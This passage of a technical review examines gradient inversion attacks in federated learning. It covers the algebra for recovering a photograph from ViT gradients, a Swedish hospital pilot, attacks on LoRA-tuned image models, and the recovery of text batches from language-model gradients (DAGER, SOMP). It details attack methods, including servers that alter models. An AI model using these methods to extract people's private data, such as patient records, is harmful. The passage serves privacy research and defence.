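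The revised study also includes RetinaNet, an older convolutional detector, and DETR, which adds a transformer to a ResNet. RetinaNet normally comes with frozen BatchNorm layers, so a failed attack on it in training mode would be little evidence that a client using the standard version is safe. The detector measurements also assume that the attacker knows every bounding box in the image, which a real attacker would have to work out.

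### A photograph that needs no search

An earlier version of the study called such failures "empirical proofs of infeasibility" and took them as strong evidence that the gradients don't contain the images. ViT-B/16 is a good test of this claim because an attacker can calculate a single photograph from the model's gradient without a search.

The network cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches. For the patch x(p) at position p, it computes

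z(p) = E·x(p) + b + e(p)

Here E is a matrix of weights that all patches share, b is a bias, and e(p) is a list of 768 adjustable numbers that belongs to position p. This list is the position embedding, and it tells the network where the patch was. A small change in e(p) changes z(p) by the same amount, so the gradient of e(p) is exactly the error signal δ(p) at that position. The gradient of the shared weights is

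∂ℓ/∂E = Σₚ δ(p)·x(p)ᵀ

The attacker receives the left-hand side and every δ(p), so the equations are linear in the pixels, which are the only unknowns. For each of the 768 pixel values in a patch, the attacker has 768 equations in 196 unknowns, one for each patch position.

In a tiny example, an image has two patches of one pixel each, with values 1 and 0.5, and the network turns each patch into two numbers. If the error signals are (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), the gradient of E is (0.25, 0.25). The attacker solves

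0.2a + 0.1b = 0.25  and  0.1a + 0.3b = 0.25

and gets a = 1 and b = 0.5.

The method needs the gradient of the position embeddings, and the error signals at the 196 positions must be linearly independent. If they are nearly dependent, rounding errors will blur the reconstructed image. If these conditions are met, the gradient from which Valadi and colleagues recovered only noise contained the whole photograph. The network turns the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values in each patch into 768 numbers, so this step need not lose anything, although they suggest that 16 × 16 patches quickly destroy local detail.

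Zhang and colleagues have experimental results that fit the algebra. They attacked a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with the gradient of only one part of the network at a time:

| Part of the gradient | Weights (millions) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.65 | 43.7 |
| Patch and position embeddings | 0.59 | 67.4 |
| Attention layers | 28.34 | 39.6 |
| Fully connected layers in the blocks | 56.66 | 37.0 |
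| Normalisation layers | 0.05 | 36.6 |
| Output layers | 0.01 | 19.0 |

The embeddings have less than 1 per cent of the weights, and matching them alone worked much better than matching the full gradient. Among the remaining parts, the attention layers, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise, did best, but their lead over the fully connected layers is about the size of the variation between images. Even the tiny normalisation layers were only 3 dB behind.

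Batching protects a ViT from this calculation. In a batch of two photographs, the gradient of a position embedding is the average of two error signals, so the attacker no longer knows either one.

### What repeated failure can show

Valadi and colleagues argue that their failures were systematic across many runs, starting points and settings. That is good evidence that this attack doesn't work on these networks, but much weaker evidence about other attacks. All the runs used the same distance, image prior and kind of search, so they could all have failed for the same reason.

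They also point out that recognisable structure appeared within the first few iterations on Swin-T, so detecting a leak should not require a longer search. This holds for leaks the standard search can find, but CI-Net's untrained generator recovered batches that ordinary gradient matching had failed to reconstruct, at least with sigmoid activations.

They also argue that the basic objective has hardly changed in seven years, which suggests to them that the gradient itself sets the limit. Progress elsewhere is a reason for caution. The September 2026 peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi got past a proved limit on methods that isolate single images, though only for networks that begin with a fully connected layer and ReLU. The proof was correct, but it covered only attacks that stop after recovering the isolated images.

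To show that a gradient lacks the information needed to reconstruct an image, a researcher would have to find a clearly different image that produces the same gradient. Pan and colleagues did this for a network with a very narrow first layer. Valadi and colleagues argue that many inputs produce similar gradients in complex networks, but similar gradients may only mean that the attacker needs more precise arithmetic or a better search.

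Failed attacks can still help a client choose a network and a batch size. An attacker with today's standard tools will probably recover less from a ConvNeXt-T trained on batches of 32 than from a Swin-T trained on single photographs. However, the server can keep the gradients, and later tools might recover more from them.

### A hospital pilot in Sweden

Two Swedish health-care providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They chose federated learning to avoid giving each other patient data, so the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) had to decide whether exchanging model weights would disclose that data anyway. IMY advised them in autumn 2022 and published its reasoning in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

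IMY concluded that it could not rule this out, because the weights might "remember" patient records. In its English summary, IMY described obtaining the other party's data as "possible, albeit cumbersome". The providers thought it would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. A disclosure needs a legal basis, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

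Valadi and colleagues write that the project was not extended as a result, and they present the case as an example of fear of gradient inversion. One of them works at AI Sweden, the national centre that supported the pilot. But the attacks IMY names are membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion. Both start from the finished shared model and the attacker's own patient records. The data were also entries such as sex, age and length of stay, not images.

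IMY's account of model inversion is not very convincing. In it, the attacker changes a made-up record until the model predicts readmission with near certainty, then assumes that the record was probably in the training data. But a record found this way only describes a patient the model predicts to be high-risk, and that patient may not exist.

Gradient inversion would have been a better reason to worry. With only two participants, each provider can work out the other's update after every exchange, even though the weights are averaged. If both count equally, and one provider's weight is 0.4 and the average is 0.5, the other's must be 0.6. Short records are also easier to recover than photographs if they go straight into a fully connected layer with ReLU. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered a complete batch of 64 such records from a single training step. The two providers planned several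 passes over their data between exchanges, which would make an attack harder.

The failed attacks on ImageNet classifiers are therefore poor evidence about this pilot in either direction. IMY limited its conclusion to the set-up it assessed. It suggested simpler models, less training and differential privacy as possible remedies, but the pilot did not test any of them.

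## Transformers: fine-tuned image models and batches of text

An attacker can calculate a single photograph from the gradient of a ViT-B/16, although Valadi and colleagues recovered almost nothing but noise from the same network. The calculation needs the gradients of the patch layer and the position embeddings. Clients who fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data often train neither, and send only small corrections to other layers. Attacks on image models fine-tuned this way work for one to four images and mostly fail for sixteen. On text, attackers have recovered batches of 128 sentences almost word for word from networks with many skip connections.

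### What a transformer changes

A transformer works on tokens, which are patches in an image model and words or parts of words in a language model. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, whose length is the width of the model. Linear layers apply the same weights to every token separately, while attention mixes tokens only within one sentence or image.

An attacker can treat the input to each linear layer as a batch of tokens. The layer's gradient is the same product of error signals and inputs that SPEAR factors, but with a row for each token instead of each image, so one 224 × 224 photograph counts as 196 inputs. Transformers also normalise each token separately, so a batch's gradient remains a plain average of the gradients of its images or sentences.

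Position embeddings are a weak point if the client trains them, because their gradient gives the attacker the error signals. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, used these signals to solve linear equations for the inputs of the first attention layer. This works only if attention directly follows the embeddings. In a standard ViT, a normalisation layer comes first and a skip connection runs around the attention layer. Part of the error signal then bypasses the weights whose gradients appear in the equations, so the equations no longer hold. The gradient of the patch layer offers a way around this problem. Lu and colleagues advised clients to use fixed position embeddings or to keep the embeddings' gradient private.

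### Low-rank updates and misplaced patches

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. The client freezes the pretrained weights W₀ of a layer and trains a correction made of two narrow matrices:

W = W₀ + A·B

If W₀ is d × d, then A is d × r and B is r × d, where r is the rank. In ViT-Small, a rank of 128 cuts the gradient from about 21 million entries to 3.5 million. The patch layer and the position embeddings usually stay frozen, so the client unintentionally follows the advice of Lu and colleagues.

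*Breaking the Privacy Promise* motivates its attack by showing that existing attacks on a LoRA-tuned ViT-Small often produce pictures with the patches in the wrong places. To see why this can happen, suppose two patches have input values of 0.9 and 0.4 and error signals of 0.2 and 0.5. A weight that both patches share has the gradient 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.38. If the patches swap places and take their error signals with them, the sum is still 0.38. Frozen position embeddings add different fixed numbers at each position, so a jumbled picture gives a slightly different gradient, but the difference is evidently too small to guide the search well.

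The server in this attack makes the position embeddings trainable and adds new ones at the input of every later block. Each position has its own gradient for these embeddings. In the example, these gradients are (0.2, 0.5) for the original and (0.5, 0.2) for the swapped version, so the attacker can tell the two apart. The attack matches these gradients along with those of the LoRA matrices and the last layer.

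The researchers call their server honest-but-curious because the new embeddings are a legitimate component that does not harm the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.8 per cent with them and 97.7 without. But the server adds them on purpose, and under Geiping and colleagues' definition an honest-but-curious server may not change the architecture. The method is better described as an altered-model attack that a client would find hard to object to.

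On single CIFAR-10 images, the trainable embeddings raised the PSNR of GIAS, an older attack that searches with an image generator, from 15.77 to 25.91 dB and improved its LPIPS from 0.12 to 0.022. Both versions used the same generator, so the improvement must come from the extra gradients. Without a generator, the extra gradients helped much less. GradViT, an attack that searches the pixels directly, gained 1.6 dB, and the matching attack from *APRIL* lost 0.7 dB.

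The scores also depend on the starting weights. The usual LoRA recipe starts one of the two matrices at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero in the first step. The scores above come from a version that starts both at random values. With the usual recipe, the trainable embeddings raised the score from 13.48 to 23.47 dB, about the same gain as with random values. With a backbone pretrained on CIFAR images instead of ImageNet, the gain was only 2.6 dB, from 15.08 to 17.67.

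Lowering the rank did not protect the images. At rank 16, making the embeddings trainable still added 10.67 dB. A client who wants protection should therefore pay more attention to which parameters are trainable than to how many.

Batch size had a much larger effect. These are average PSNR scores in decibels:

| Images in the batch | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trainable position embeddings | 25.91 | 20.97 | 13.71 | 11.83 |
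| Faces (64 × 64), trainable position embeddings | 22.44 | 17.25 | 12.79 | 11.89 |
| Faces (64 × 64), frozen position embeddings | 12.48 | 11.00 | 10.80 | 10.63 |

For batches of 16 images, the scores are close to what a plain grey rectangle often gets, although the researchers show some recognisable pictures from such batches. The decline makes sense because all the images in a batch share one set of position embeddings, so a gradient averaged over 16 images gives little information about where any one image's patches belong.

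A test of secure aggregation supports this explanation. When the server received only the sum of the updates from four clients with four images each, the attack reached 13.5 dB and an LPIPS of 0.100, compared with 13.7 dB and 0.103 for a single client's batch of 16. Summing the small batches protected the images about as well as using one batch of 16.

Clients who trained for several steps were also hard to attack. With 16 images and two to eight steps, the trainable embeddings raised GIAS from about 11 dB to 13.1–13.6 dB. GradViT without the embeddings scored about 14 dB in the same tests, but its LPIPS was worse.

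A server that also plants weights can do better on large batches. PEFTLeak, which plants weights to isolate single patches, scored an SSIM of 0.585 on batches of 32, compared with 0.110 for the position-embedding attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* describes PEFTLeak's lead at these sizes as marginal, which is true of PSNR but not of SSIM. However, PEFTLeak stopped working once clients had trained the planted weights. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extended this approach to LoRA on both image and language models, with a server that poisons the pretrained weights.

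### Testing words against the gradient

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, attack language models as an honest-but-curious server. They use the gradient of the query layer, a linear layer that prepares each token for attention:

∂ℓ/∂W = Σₜ zₜ·δₜᵀ

Here zₜ is the input of token t and δₜ holds its error signals. Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token inputs. If the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the model's width, the columns span only a subspace of the possible inputs, and the true inputs lie in that subspace.

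Suppose the width is 3 and a client's two tokens have the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The columns of the gradient might be (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.1, 0.1). In each column the third number is the sum of the other two, as it is for any weighted sum of the two inputs. The attacker checks each word in the vocabulary for the same relation. A word with the input (1, 1, 0) fails because 1 + 1 is not 0, while (1, 0, 1) passes. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so testing all of them at every position is easy. A wrong word would pass only by an unlikely coincidence.

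The first layer's gradient reveals which words occur and, in GPT-2, at which positions. To sort them into sentences, the attacker uses the second layer, where attention has mixed each token with the earlier ones in its sentence. The attacker extends a partial sentence by one candidate word, runs it through the first block, and checks whether the result lies in the space spanned by the second layer's gradient. In one batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens, the first-layer check left fewer than 300 candidates for the opening words, and the second-layer check narrowed these to the correct 32.

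Petrov and colleagues scored their reconstructions with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in words with the original and is 100 for a perfect match. These are the scores for sentences from film reviews:

| Sentences in the batch | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (width 768) | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B (width 4,096) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

Recovery from GPT-2 drops sharply once the number of tokens approaches the model's width, because the columns then span the whole space and every word passes the test. Larger batches can be recovered from a larger model. Recovering a batch of 128 from LLaMA-2 took more than two hours.

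Running several local training steps barely affected the attack. When a client trained GPT-2 on 16 sentences for 40 steps (ten passes in batches of four), the score was still 95.4. Every step's gradient mixes almost the same token inputs, so the sum of the gradients spans the same space. A higher learning rate lowered the score to 84.2 because the inputs to the second layer then drift during training.

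The test also works on LoRA gradients if the batch has fewer tokens than the rank. With a rank of 256 and batches of four, the score was about 95 once the client had trained long enough for both matrices to move away from zero. The attack on ViT-Small doesn't have this limit. A CIFAR image cut into 4 × 4 patches has 64 tokens, four times a rank of 16, but the image could still be recovered with the help of the position embeddings.

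Models such as BERT are harder to attack. Every token attends to the whole sentence, so the second layer's inputs depend on words not yet chosen, and the attacker can't build the sentence word by word. With eight film-review sentences, the score fell to 37.1. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the word-by-word test with a search that moves dummy embeddings towards the space spanned by the gradient. It scored about 60 on a model of this kind with batches of up to 16 sequences. It also tolerates noise, recovering more than 70 per cent of the words at a level where DAGER recovered almost none.

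### Larger batches and longer texts

In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) tried to get around the limit on the number of tokens. Their attack builds a pool of plausible words from the gradients, assembles candidate sentences with the help of a language model, and computes the gradient each candidate would produce. It then selects the few candidates whose gradients add up most closely to the observed gradient.

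They tested it on film reviews of up to 512 tokens and GPT-J, a model with six billion weights:

| Reviews in the batch | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |

Li and Li label these scores ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words. But the scores for four and eight reviews are identical to the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix, which count matching pairs of neighbouring words. Their figures for DAGER are also lower than its theory predicts. Four reviews have at most 2,048 tokens, half of GPT-J's width, so DAGER should have recovered them almost perfectly. Either DAGER's test is fragile on long texts or Li and Li's own implementation of DAGER is weak. If their implementation is weak, their lead is smaller than it looks.

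The GPT-2 result is more informative because eight film reviews almost certainly have more tokens than GPT-2's width of 768, yet SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 87.4. The token limit therefore seems to come from DAGER's test, and the full gradient still contains a great deal of information about the text beyond that limit. Li and Li also recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews.

SOMP did no better than DAGER with several local steps, scoring 95.3 under the same conditions (ten passes in batches of four). It is more sensitive to noise than to local training. Even for a single sentence, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 cut its score to 26.7.

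### Radiology reports

*Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tested an altered-model attack on medical text. The server inserts a layer of 1,000 neurons with graded cut-offs, as in *Robbing the Fed*, directly after the token embeddings of a small transformer. In a simulation of six hospitals, the attack recovered between 31 and 44 per cent of sentences exactly at batch sizes from 64 to 256. For discharge summaries and GPT-2's vocabulary, the share fell from 42.1 per cent at a batch size of 64 to 37.3 per cent at 256.

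These batch sizes count stretches of 32 tokens, and a report usually fills between 5 and 40 stretches. A batch of 256 may therefore contain only a few dozen reports, but it has 8,192 tokens. If all the tokens were different and spread evenly over the 1,000 bands between cut-offs, about one in eight would have a band to itself at a batch size of 64, and about one in 3,600 at 256. Repeated words explain part of the gap between this estimate and the reported results, since two copies of a word blend into the same word and medical reports repeat many words. Even so, such a gentle decline is surprising.

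The exact rates are not reliable. When Parampottupadam and colleagues repeated the experiments, the rate for discharge summaries at a batch size of 64 rose from 42.1 to 64.69 per cent. They also say that the attack sorts words by matching them to position embeddings, although the inserted layer comes before the network adds these. Their evidence shows that an altered model leaks medical text in batches of this size, but not how much.

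Their comparison of vocabularies shows how the choice of tokens affects a leak. With a vocabulary made for radiology, the attack recovered 18.1 per cent of 1,440 clinical terms, compared with 12.5 per cent with GPT-2's. A radiology vocabulary has a single token for "pneumothorax", while GPT-2's splits it into several pieces, and the attack must get every piece right to recover the word.

### Why images are harder

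Transformers have a skip connection around every attention layer and every group of fully connected layers, and DAGER recovers text from them exactly. Unlike R-GAP, DAGER works forwards, so it never has to separate the two parts of a block's output. The attacker guesses some words, runs them through the known network, including its skip connections, and checks the result against the gradient. Kalikman and colleagues accordingly treat skip connections as known parts of the model that the attacker can compute. The results show that skip connections don't prevent recovery when an attacker can check guesses one at a time. None of these studies removed the skip connections, so we can't tell from them whether skip connections make text easier to recover.

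This kind of checking is difficult with a standard ResNet. The gradient of its 64 first-layer filters spans at most 64 dimensions, too few to contain the patches of even one photograph, so the correct patches would fail the test. BatchNorm in training mode would also defeat DAGER's second test and SOMP's selection of candidates, for the same reason it defeats peeling.

A ViT-B/16 whose patch layer is trained is closer to the text case. The layer takes patches of 768 values and has 768 outputs, so its gradient can define a space that contains the patches of up to three photographs, 588 in all, and excludes most other patches. But the attacker can't test every possible patch, because with 256 levels for each value there are about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ of them.

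The space also contains every mixture of the true patches. In the example with width 3, the halfway point between the two tokens is (0.5, 0.5, 1), which passes the test just as the tokens do. No word in the vocabulary has that input, so an attacker on text never considers it. But a blend of two patches from a photograph is also a possible patch, so an attacker on images can't rule it out this way.

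The image generator in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* partly substitutes for a vocabulary, an idea its designers say they took from attacks on text. It excludes pictures that look nothing like photographs, but its output varies continuously, so small errors remain that an attack on text would remove by rounding to the nearest word. Even the average of 27.64 dB that the attack reached on single CIFAR-10 images, with a stronger consensus term, corresponds to a typical error of about 4 per cent of the pixel range.
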